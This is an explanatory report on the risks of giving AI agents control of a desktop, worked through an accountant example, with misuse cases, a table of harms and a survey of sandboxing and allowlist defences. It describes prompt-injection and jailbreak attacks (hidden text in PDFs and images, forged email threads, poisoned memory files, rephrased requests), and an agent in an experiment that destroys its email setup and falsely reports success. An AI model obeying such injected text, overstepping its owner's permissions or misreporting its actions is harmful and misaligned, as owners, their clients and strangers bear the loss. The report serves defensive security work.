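The argument that control of the whole desktop raises the stakes does not apply to owners who misuse their own machines. An accountant, for example, can already delete her own files and write to her own clients. If she jailbreaks her agent to do something harmful, it gains no rights that she didn't already have.

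Malicious owners may gain skill and speed. Krebs on Security reports that a Russian-speaking attacker, whom Amazon judged to have limited technical ability, used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Limits on the attacker's own desktop would have been little use, because the harm came from the models' knowledge and capabilities, and an owner can usually remove such limits. The useful defences against malicious owners are the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring of its customers.

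The argument applies when the person directing the agent lacks the owner's rights, such as someone who sends an email containing injected instructions or a guest at an unlocked laptop. It also applies to mistakes like the one that emptied Yue's inbox. A company laptop is an intermediate case, because the employer can set limits that the employee cannot remove.

#### Terminal access alone may matter more

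An agent with a terminal can read files, run programs and send data without using the mouse. In CUAHarm, agents completed more than twice as many harmful computer tasks through a terminal as through a graphical interface, which suggests that the graphical desktop adds relatively little to the danger.

That gap has probably narrowed since, and the two kinds of access overlap because an agent that controls the desktop can often open a terminal window. Anthropic has partly blocked this in Claude Code by letting its screen control click in a terminal but not type there. Desktop control also lets an agent use things that are awkward to reach by typed commands, such as a website where the owner is already signed in or a business program that works only through its own windows.

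Developers can also restrict a terminal more easily than a desktop. Claude Code can run its commands in a sandbox that limits files and network connections, but its screen control works on the owner's actual desktop. An agent with only a sandboxed terminal could therefore be less dangerous than one that controls the mouse. The objection does show that "the whole desktop" describes the problem loosely. The risk depends on how much of the account an agent can use by any means, so taking away the mouse achieves little if the agent keeps an unrestricted terminal.

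#### Operating systems already guard sensitive actions

The password prompts and macOS permissions described earlier make it harder for an agent to damage the operating system or access another person's account on the same machine.

These protections do much less for the accountant's own data. Emailing a client's tax return or deleting a workbook doesn't require an administrator's password, because she does these things every day. Once she has granted the two macOS permissions, they stay in force for later tasks. In the invented example above, nearly all of the possible loss comes from actions her account can perform without further approval from the operating system.

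Some services have stronger protection. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separation of privilege, in which an important action needs two keys held by different people or systems. A bank applies this principle when it texts a code to the customer's phone before paying a new recipient. An agent that controls only the laptop cannot complete such a payment unless the customer's text messages also appear there.

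Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-established techniques from operating-system security would reduce many of the weaknesses they found, although some abilities of these agents remain insecure by design. These techniques help only if someone sets them up, and an agent that runs under its owner's everyday account bypasses most of them.

#### A remote agent with the same logins could do as much

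An agent on a provider's server can read the accountant's email and cloud files if she signs it in to them. Willison has collected several cases in which researchers showed that such agents could leak data. In May 2026, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. As soon as the user opened one of these messages, images in it could pass download links for the user's files to an attacker. In September 2025, hidden text in a PDF made an agent in Notion, an online workspace, put a list of clients and their revenue into a web search that the attacker could read.

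Neither attack needed control of a desktop, so the objection is right about anything stored online. A remote agent with access to the accountant's email, bank and cloud backup could reach most of what the agent in the example could. Moving an agent to a server protects the files and programs that exist only on her laptop, and the accounts she never signs in to on the server.

The main difference is that the accountant has to give a remote agent access to her accounts one by one, whereas on her own laptop she would have to take that access away. Remote services are also easier to repair, since the vendor can close a leak for every customer at once. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks he had recorded by June 2025, usually by blocking the route the data took out. People who combine tools from different sources on their own computers have to find and block those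 routes themselves.

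## Who is harmed when a jailbroken agent acts, and how

The expected-loss formula adds up all the losses, but different people bear them. An agent that acts against its training can empty its owner's bank account, expose the private records of people who trusted her, or attack strangers.

The table below also labels the evidence for each harm. A harm is "observed" if someone has documented it in real use, "tested" if researchers have produced it in an experiment, and "projected" if it follows from what agents can do but has been neither documented nor tested. The table has two columns of labels because most documented cases involve criminals who ran an AI model from their own systems. Cases in which an attacker turned someone else's agent against its owner or other people are rarer, but they matter more to a person deciding how much control of a laptop to give an agent.

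| Who is harmed | Harm | Criminal using AI from their own systems | Outsider misusing someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Stolen logins | Observed | Observed, on company servers |
| | Stolen money | Observed | Tested |
| | Copied files | Observed | Tested |
| | Damaged or deleted files | Observed | Tested |
| | Surveillance | Observed | Projected |
| | Weakened security settings | Observed | Projected |
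| | Lasting access for an intruder | Observed | Tested |
| Clients and contacts | Leaked records | Observed | Tested |
| | Fraud from a genuine account | Projected | Projected |
| Strangers | Intrusion into their systems | Observed | Observed |
| | Harassment and defamation | Observed | Tested |
| | Fake accounts and influence campaigns | Observed | Projected |

Most of the "observed" labels rest on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases and could see only people who used its own models, so the cases show that these harms happen, but not how often. Most of the hacking also used code and typed commands, with little need for a mouse.

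### The owner

Logins are especially valuable to a thief because one often leads to others. In one case Anthropic investigated, a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to steal credentials from an AI company's automated testing system, which ran on the company's servers rather than a personal computer. The criminal planted instructions in material the system would read, and the system handed over the credentials it held, including the company's paid access keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used those keys to continue the attack, and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

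For personal computers, the evidence comes mainly from tests. Chen and colleagues hid text in an image, and the text led an agent on a simulated Windows machine to send the saved Wi-Fi passwords to an attacker. In another of their tests, an agent sent out confidential customer data after a forged email thread made it appear that its user had approved the release.

Some OpenClaw owners exposed their logins without anyone tricking the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that their owners had left open to the internet, according to Krebs on Security. A visitor to a misconfigured page could read every password and key the agent used, along with months of private messages. The visitor could also alter what the agent showed its owner, for example by filtering out certain messages. O'Reilly documented the exposure, not actual thefts,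 so surveillance through someone's own agent is still a projection, though a plausible one because a desktop agent already takes screenshots all day.

One Russian espionage group that uses AI in the ordinary way has gone further. It linked its own browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts, suppressed the read receipts so that nobody would notice, and copied the conversations in bulk. It also gained access to live camera streams. On some Windows machines, its malware blocked security updates so that the computer would not detect newly discovered threats.

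#### Destroyed files

Chen and colleagues combined a corrupted add-on with an email containing a trigger word to make an agent delete personal files across a whole system. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a more ordinary series of events led to destruction. A researcher who did not own the agent told it a fictional password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails. After the researcher twice approved the idea, it wiped its entire local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand.

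The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had lost his email program. An owner who trusts such a false report may not look for the damage until it is harder to repair. The accountant's cloud backup would only partly help, because it would soon copy the damaged files too, although many services keep older versions.

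#### Access that outlasts the attack

Intruders usually want to be able to return. The Russian group registered its own devices in victims' organizations, and a French-speaking political hacker tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would probably bring the infection back.

An attacker can use an agent's memory to regain influence over it later, without malware. In the same experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution", a set of rules for running a chat server. The agent stored a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. They later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the date, the agent tried to make other agents shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and the agent removed those people from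 the server. The agent also shared the document with another agent without being asked. The only trace on the machine was a link in a text file, which a virus scanner would not normally flag.

The owner may also pay for the attacker's work and come under suspicion for it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, stole AI access keys from several victims and used the keys to run further attacks. They used one key for about three weeks. Anthropic points out that activity on a stolen key appears to come from its legitimate owner. An attack run through the accountant's agent would likewise appear to come from her, because the agent uses her account and internet connection.

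### Clients and contacts

The accountant's clients did not install her agent and have no say in what it can open. They are in a similar position to people whose data is held by a large software company. Anthropic describes a breach of one such company in which suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The thieves then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

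A leak from one person's inbox can be just as serious for the people whose information it contains. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the agent that forwarded a Social Security number also passed on bank and medical details. A client can replace a leaked bank account number with some trouble, but not a medical history.

Clients also trust messages from their accountant, and an attacker can exploit that trust. Shapira and colleagues tested whether an agent would accept an impostor as its owner. One researcher changed their display name on the chat platform Discord to match the owner's. In the channel where the agent already knew the researcher, it detected that the underlying account number had not changed and rejected the impostor. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative control.

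Another researcher later used the same trick to tell the agent, falsely, that a named man was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone it could. The agent emailed its full mailing list, and within minutes recipients were writing to ask what was going on. This was a test of defamation, not fraud, but an impostor who can get an agent to send a false accusation to all its contacts might also get it to ask them for money. The obstacle would be the agent's refusal training, which may make it more likely to refuse to send a request for money than an urgent warning.

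These results do not measure how often such attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single working examples, and some of their attempts failed. An agent refused to spread malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and it ignored more than a dozen versions of a fake system command. In most of the worst incidents, the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and a stronger model might have done better. All the agents also had unusually free access to their virtual machines.

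### First case: an outsider redirects the accountant's agent

Suppose someone posing as a new client sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the accountant's agent follows them while sorting her mail. This is a prompt injection, not a jailbreak. The table shows what happens next if nobody notices.

| When | What happens | Who loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | The agent sends the folder of client tax returns to an outside address | Clients | Tested, with similar data |
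| Same day | The intruder uses password-reset emails to enter her bookkeeping service | The accountant | Projected |
| Next week | Clients receive new payment details from her real address, and some of them pay | Clients | Projected |
| Next month | The intruder threatens to publish the returns unless she pays | The accountant and her clients | Observed, against larger organizations |
| Tax season | Someone files false refund claims in the clients' names | Clients and the tax authority | Projected |

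The accountant's clients may lose more than she does. If ten of the 40 each pay a false invoice for $4,000, they lose $40,000 in total, not counting any losses from misuse of their identities. She has to tell all 40 what happened, persuade them that she did not write the messages, and perhaps answer to a regulator.

Changing her passwords would not be enough to end the attack. The intruder may have left an instruction in the agent's memory, as in the constitution experiment, or opened a session that stays active after the change. She would have to check for both, probably without the agent's help, since she could no longer rely on its reports.

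### Strangers

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were using AI agents to carry out attacks, not just to advise on them. In one case, someone used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. The criminal let Claude choose which data to take. Claude also analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much ransom to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

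Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These people were the models' own users, but strangers can also suffer when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent, as happened when the attack on Cline put OpenClaw on thousands of machines.

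#### Harassment and surveillance

In spring 2026, the French-speaking hacker mentioned above attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the hacker got inside at least 14 of them. From one political campaign platform, the hacker's agents took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then built a dark web search engine that let visitors look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. It combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers. Anthropic attributes the entire search engine to this one person.

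States have used the same models against their critics. One of the clearest documented jailbreaks in real use is a Chinese case in which a user asked Claude for a weekly report to help suppress unrest. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control", in some cases through interrogation or close monitoring.

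In other cases, jailbreaking is harder to tell from plain compliance. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller, harmless-looking pieces. In other surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions without anyone having to get past a refusal. A group in northern Yemen hid the purpose of its work and used Claude Code to help write guidance software for a rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

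#### Fake accounts and influence campaigns

Agents make political content easy to produce but do not guarantee an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. 70 matching accounts on X promoted them, and more than 250 fake accounts added comments. The agency took different political sides in different places, which suggests it was working for paying clients. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little response from real readers.

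A much smaller operation in the Central African Republic probably reached more people than the network of 70 websites. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station, which broadcast it on FM. The same operator had Claude score the station's staff against political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic placed the radio campaign in category four and the website network in category two on a scale from one to six that researchers use to measure how far such campaigns spread. The radio campaign ranked higher because the station already had a transmitter and listeners.

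### Second case: the accountant defrauds others

Suppose instead that the accountant herself is short of money. She asks her agent to write to her clients, telling them to pay tax bills that don't exist into an account she controls. The agent refuses, so she jailbreaks it. The agent then opens her clients' returns and writes 40 letters, each with the right name and tax reference and a believable sum.

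Her clients have little reason to doubt the letters, which come from her real address and contain figures that only she and the tax authority should know. If a client writes back with a question, the agent can answer it using the same file. Nobody has documented a desktop agent committing exactly this kind of fraud, so it remains a projection.

The jailbreak saves her little work, since she has only 40 clients and could write the letters herself over a weekend. The agent would help her more if she moved on to strangers and needed hundreds of fake customers to recommend her firm. One criminal group in Anthropic's investigation had already automated this kind of work, using software that created accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks, and stored them for later use.

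In this second case, the provider's records contain her request, the refusal and the jailbreak, and the provider can ban her account. In the first case, the outsider may have no account with the provider, and the records show the victim's agent doing the harm, so banning the victim's account would punish the wrong person.

### A simulated company network

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of how much harm current models could do to strangers if nothing held them back. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company with valuable research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model was told to gain administrative control of the research systems. It started without login details and received no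 further help.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. Both Astra models did original security research during their runs, testing their own hypotheses and building tools.

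Progress has been fast. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier AISI network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts in AISI's tests.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company's network would be. A setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Its computers had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

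AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports. More computing time, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the models' performance. AISI's warning is about the models' underlying ability, so it is compatible with Haigh's warning about what they could do to a real organization. The underlying ability does have limits, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest "Elite" challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate test on real software and hardware.

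AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, which roughly imitates a jailbreak that never fails, but real jailbreaks are less reliable. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run processed 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a criminal's jailbreak would have to keep working throughout. The model or a separate classifier could interrupt the attack at any point, and the provider could close the account.

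That protection depends on the model staying on the provider's servers. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Fakti.bg, AISI expects open-weight models could reach the level of the Zero Energy results in 2027. Criminals could then run one on their own machines, where no provider could cut off their access.

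### What an agent adds for a criminal

Agents supply skill to people who lack it, as they did for the attacker who broke into more than 600 network devices. But according to Krebs on Security, that attacker gave up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones, so the skill agents could supply in early 2026 was limited. The Zero Energy results suggest that agents can now supply more.

Agents also save attackers time. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One person can also run many agents at once. A Chinese group had 13 of them collecting documents on a schedule, unsupervised.

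A small calculation illustrates why cheap labour matters to someone like the accountant. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *v* what the criminal gains from a success, and *c* the cost of an attempt. The attack is worth making when

*p* × *v* > *c*

Suppose an attack on a small accounting practice has a 2% chance of bringing in $20,000, so it is worth $400 on average. A criminal who must pay a skilled helper $600 for two days' work won't attack the practice. If an agent can make the attempt for $50, the average profit is $350, and the same agent can try a thousand practices. These figures are invented, but Anthropic makes the same argument from its cases, in which lower costs made previously marginal targets worthwhile. In the expected-loss formula, lower costs raise *a*, the chance that anyone attacks the accountant.

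The calculation leaves out work that people still do. In Anthropic's cases, they chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. A criminal with a thousand victims has to collect a thousand payments without being caught, and an agent may not be much help with that. Anthropic also found no simple link between autonomy and damage, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

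### The comparison with ordinary malware

Much of this was possible before AI agents. Criminals have long had programs that copy saved passwords and remote-access tools that let them watch a victim's screen and move the mouse. Anthropic describes the attacks in its 2026 cases as familiar. The malware that the Iranian developer built with Claude's help recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and extracted passwords from Chrome. Once finished, it did not need an AI model on the victim's computer.

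Malware also has advantages over a hijacked agent. It does the same thing every time, never refuses, and keeps working if an AI provider closes an account. A criminal who already has a remote-access tool on the accountant's laptop can manually do nearly everything described in the first case. For the accountant, installing security updates and being careful about downloads matter at least as much as choosing a model that resists jailbreaks.

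A hijacked agent differs from malware mainly in how the attacker gets in. Malware has to reach the computer, run, and avoid detection. An accountant whose agent is hijacked has already installed it, given it permission to use her programs, and signed it in to her accounts. Antivirus software mostly looks for malicious code and suspicious behaviour by programs, so it may not flag an approved program for attaching a tax return to an email, which looks like ordinary work.

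An agent can also understand what it finds. A simple password stealer takes whatever matches its patterns and leaves a person to sort through it. An agent could read the accountant's correspondence, notice that one client is about to pay a large tax bill, and write to him that afternoon. A human intruder with a remote-access tool could do the same, but would have to read for hours for each victim, so the agent's advantage is again mostly the human time it saves.

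AI is also changing malware. The Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. Intruders can also use malware to enter a network and then manipulate the agents inside it. Researchers at Orca Security warn that an intruder may find it easier to manipulate a company's AI agents than to attack the next machine directly, according to Krebs on Security. Antivirus software may stop the malware that lets the intruder in, but it was not built to check whether an agent should follow the instructions in an email.

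## How an agent is restricted to a few applications in a sandbox

No developer can guarantee that an agent will ignore a malicious email, so a cautious owner also limits what the agent could do if it obeyed one. Anthropic calls this containment, and it involves two measures that people often confuse. An application allowlist restricts which programs the agent may operate, while a sandbox restricts what any program the agent runs can access.

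If the accountant puts only her spreadsheet program on an allowlist, the agent can no longer click in her email, but the spreadsheet program still runs with all her permissions, and its Open window lists every client's files. If she instead uses a sandbox that holds one client's folder, the agent can start any program installed there, but none of them can open another client's tax return.

### Layers of restriction, from weakest to strongest

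The weakest restriction is an instruction in the prompt, such as "use only the spreadsheet program". Pirch and colleagues point out that OpenClaw and similar agents keep security guidance in text files that only the model interprets, so text the model reads later can override the guidance.

A check in the harness is firmer because ordinary code compares each action with a rule before carrying it out. In OpenAI's sample program for developers, the agent edits a note on a guest machine, and the code that carries out its actions allows only Select All, Save and typing one fixed note. Few real tasks are that narrow, and a harness can check only the actions that pass through it. The check must also happen before the action. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of flaws in Claude Code that let the program process files in a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder.

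If the accountant creates a separate user account for the agent, the operating system normally stops programs running under that account from opening her private files or using the logins saved in her browser. Those programs can still open anything the accounts share and use the internet.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can enforce narrower limits than an account can. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so a kernel rule can confine one program to one folder. Claude Code has a sandbox of this type for the commands it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox's rules also cover any script or program that a command starts. According to InfoQ, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file tools and its connections to outside services run outside the sandbox unless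 the owner encloses the whole program in a larger one.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An intruder who defeats that kernel still has to break through the software running the virtual machine to reach the real computer. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic runs the code Claude writes in a Linux virtual machine on the owner's computer, while the part that reads and writes files in connected folders runs directly on the computer. *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis by the security firm Pluto Security, found no firewall rules inside the virtual machine, so confinement depends mostly on the virtual machine's outer boundary. The analysis also found that Claude's computer-use tools operate directly on the owner's computer, so the virtual machine does not confine Claude's clicks.

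The strongest option is a separate computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a service that gives the agent a PC in the cloud, which the company can discard if an attacker takes over the agent. Agent Sandbox's guide *Computer Use* describes a tool for running agents on servers that gives each agent its own desktop or browser. A spare laptop would also work, but Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated machine is expensive, inconvenient and cut off from the files its owner is working on.

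This order ranks the barriers by how hard they are to break, but protection also depends on how much the owner lets through them. If the accountant gives a virtual machine internet access and shares her whole Documents folder with it, her clients are worse protected than if she gives the agent a second account containing one file.

### Network destinations and stored logins

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out sensitive files, while one with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. It might escape by altering a settings file that a program outside the sandbox later reads.

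Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to files outside the working folder, but that rule doesn't stop a command from reading them. The network limit therefore has to prevent commands from sending the files' contents elsewhere. By default, sandboxed commands have no network access. If the owner permits some destinations, the traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that can refuse connections to any others.

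Permission to contact a legitimate service may also let data reach one that an attacker controls, because different services can share one internet address. Finer rules can specify which pages a program may request and whether it may only read them or also submit data. For encrypted websites, however, the sandbox has to decrypt the traffic before it can apply such rules.

The best way to protect stored logins is to keep them out of the agent's environment. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that credentials that "never enter the sandbox" cannot leak from it, whether through a user, the model or an attacker. For example, the browser built into Claude's desktop program starts without the owner's saved logins or history. But Claude's Chrome extension shares the logins in the owner's everyday browser, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application*.

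The profile gives Claude no access to the owner's accounts until the owner signs in to one. Claude therefore asks before it first acts on each outside website, and Anthropic says Claude won't buy anything or create an account without the user's input, even on an approved site. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a similar choice in ChatGPT between a built-in browser and the user's regular Chrome.

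### A permitted action and a forbidden one

Suppose the accountant sets up a virtual machine with no network connection, installs a spreadsheet program and a PDF reader, and copies in one client's folder. The harness runs outside the virtual machine because it has to send screenshots to the model in the provider's data centre. The programs the agent operates therefore cannot reach the network, but the provider still receives images of the client's figures.

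She asks the agent to copy totals from a bank statement into a workbook. The model outputs a command to type a number into a cell. The harness checks that the active window belongs to an approved program, then sends the keystrokes to it. When the agent saves the workbook, the virtual machine's operating system confirms that the agent's account has permission to change files in that folder and allows the save.

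Suppose the bank statement contains hidden text telling the agent to send the client's figures to a stranger, and the model follows it despite its instructions. The agent first tries to open a browser, but the harness blocks this because no browser is on the allowlist. The agent then types a formula that would make the spreadsheet program request a web address containing the figures. The harness allows this, since typing in the spreadsheet program is part of the job. The program requests a connection from the operating system, but the request fails because the virtual machine has no network connection.

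With an allowlist alone, the figures could have left the laptop. The agent could also have opened another client's return through the spreadsheet program's Open window, since the harness would allow every click. The virtual machine prevents this because it doesn't contain the file.

### Anthropic's permission scheme

Claude Code asks for approval the first time Claude needs a program in a session. According to Anthropic, the request lists the programs Claude would control, any extra permissions, such as clipboard access, and how many other programs Claude Code will hide while Claude works. The owner can deny the request or allow it for the rest of the session. In sessions started through Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks by message, approval expires after 30 minutes.

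Approval does not always give Claude full control:

| Type of program | What Claude can do after approval |
|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | See them in screenshots |
| Terminals and programming editors | Click and scroll, but not type |
| Everything else | Click, type and drag |

According to the training site Panaversity, users cannot change these levels, even to make one stricter. The site explains that browsers are view-only because Claude has a separate extension for web tasks, and that terminals are click-only because Claude has a separate tool for running commands. The levels therefore direct work to these other tools, which have their own checks, so Claude may still be able to browse or run commands.

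Besides the warnings for terminals and Finder described earlier, Claude Code warns the owner that System Settings can change the system's configuration. It doesn't block any of these programs, so if the accountant approves Finder to let Claude tidy one folder, she also gives it access to all the other folders.

Other features protect the owner's control over the session. Claude Code leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots, so text displayed there cannot influence the model. The owner can press Escape to stop Claude at any time, and Claude Code intercepts that key so injected instructions cannot make Claude dismiss a warning with it. Only one session can control the computer at a time.

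The desktop version also automatically denies requests to use programs on a blocklist. In Cowork, Anthropic blocks some sensitive programs by default, including those for investment, trading and cryptocurrency. The command-line version doesn't yet let owners keep such a list.

These restrictions are an allowlist that the harness enforces. Anthropic says that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", so an approved program keeps its usual access to files and the network. If the accountant approves her spreadsheet program, Claude can use it to open any client's workbook. Ending the session stops Claude from using the program, but it doesn't limit what the program can access during the session.

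### OpenAI's controls and Microsoft's workspace

OpenAI also asks the owner to approve each program, but the owner can choose "Always allow", which carries over to later tasks. OpenAI restricts the use of terminals more strictly than Anthropic does. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's guide to the feature in its Codex app, says the agent cannot operate terminal programs or Codex itself through the screen, because doing so could bypass Codex's security rules. The agent also cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security prompts. It can still run commands directly, under separate sandbox and approval settings.

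Company administrators get firmer controls. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how they can block every program by default and then list exceptions. If two rules conflict, the blocking rule applies. Employees can approve actions within these limits but cannot loosen the limits. For websites, administrators can set separate rules for access, uploads and downloads, and can stop employees from importing saved passwords and cookies into the built-in browser.

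On Windows, the allowlist rule for an ordinary program identifies it by its verified publisher and product details. If the rule checked only the file name, a malicious program could get past the allowlist by using the name of an allowed spreadsheet program.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with enterprise access off by default and said its new controls let companies start with a limited configuration and expand access later. In the company's hardest business scenarios, such as those where an agent might expose confidential information or delete data, Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result reflects how the model behaves, but an administrator's rules apply however it behaves. The accountant works alone, so she would have to set and maintain her own rules, and she could undo them by choosing "Always allow" in a hurry.

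Microsoft began by restricting access to files and the desktop rather than limiting the list of programs. In late 2025 it started testing an "agent workspace", which gives each agent its own Windows account and a desktop separate from the owner's. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that the workspace uses recognized security boundaries that the company will defend. This suggests that Microsoft would treat a bypass as a flaw to fix.

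According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent in the workspace has limited access to the owner's personal files and can request six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer test versions, the owner can allow access always, decide each time or refuse. The choice covers all six folders together, so an accountant who keeps her clients' files in Documents cannot use it to share only one client's folder.

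By default, an agent in the workspace can use any program installed for all users of the computer. To restrict the agent to fewer programs, the owner has to install programs for particular accounts instead.

| | Claude Code | OpenAI's computer use | Microsoft's agent workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the agent may use | Those the owner approves in each session | Those the owner approves, for one task or permanently | By default, all those installed for every user |
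| Files those programs can open | Any the owner can open | Any the owner can open | Six personal folders with consent, plus shared folders |
| Where the agent works | The owner's desktop | The owner's desktop | Its own desktop |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes are mainly allowlists, while Microsoft's is mainly a sandbox. In June 2026, Microsoft announced tools that let developers choose a level of isolation for each agent, from a single confined process to a cloud PC. One option runs the agent in a separate Windows session, but its first version was for non-interactive work, so it did not yet suit an agent that needs to click through programs. Microsoft was still planning to add small virtual machines for riskier tasks.

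### TClone: limits recorded from human use

An owner can easily list the approved programs, but listing every file and system call those programs need is hard. For TClone, which runs an agent in a copy of its owner's workspace, Huang and colleagues produce the second list by recording a person using the programs.

TClone builds a security profile for a program by recording the system calls, files and devices it needs while someone uses it normally. When TClone copies the workspace for an agent, it applies the profiles of the programs the agent uses. Two Linux features enforce these profiles. Seccomp limits system calls, and SELinux controls access to files, devices and network sockets. The copy has its own screen, clipboard and mouse pointer, so the limits apply to work done by clicking as well as by typed commands.

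The agent has no part in making the profile, because a hijacked agent could give itself broad permissions. A recording of a human user leaves out tools that agents use but people don't, such as Python scripts and xdotool, a program that simulates mouse and keyboard input. Someone has to add permissions for these tools.

A recording could also give the agent too much access. If the accountant opened five clients' files while making it, the profile might let the agent open all five. Huang and colleagues tested TClone's speed and memory use but not how well its profiles withstand an attacker.

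### Sandlock: limits on individual commands

Sandlock confines the individual commands and scripts that an agent runs on a Linux computer, and it needs no administrator rights. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so start-up time matters. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the tool adds about 5 milliseconds to the start-up time of each command. Docker, a widely used system for running programs in isolated containers, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same simple command.

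Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders the command may read or change. When a decision depends on what the command does, such as which internet address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the command and lets a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox, decide. The supervisor copies the address, checks it and makes the connection itself, so the command can't substitute a different address after the check. Sandlock denies any action it can't check safely.

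The supervisor can also tighten the limits during a task, for example by cutting off the network once an agent has downloaded software and begins running it. Wang and Zheng warn against judging a command's safety by its name, because an attacker can rename a tool.

A developer can also use Sandlock to split a job into stages with different rights. One stage might read private files without network access and pass only its result to a second stage, which can use the network but cannot open the files. This helps separate the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. The separation works only if the developer divides the job correctly, and even then a hijacked stage can pass harmful content to the next one.

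Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including attempts to read a forbidden file and contact an unlisted host, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all of them. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they are weak evidence that Sandlock would stop a skilled attacker. Sandlock does not defend against flaws in the kernel, and its developers recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer. It also needs a recent version of Linux, so it would not run directly on most office laptops.

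### Restricting the accountant's agent

The accountant's virtual machine contains a spreadsheet program, a PDF reader and one folder holding copies of a single client's bank statement, tax file and workbook. The table compares this virtual machine with an allowlist that permits the same two programs on her ordinary account.

| On the laptop | With the allowlist alone | In the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
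| Email program | The agent cannot operate it | Gone |
| Browser and saved sessions | The agent cannot operate the browser | Gone |
| Client tax files | All within reach through the two programs | One client's copy |
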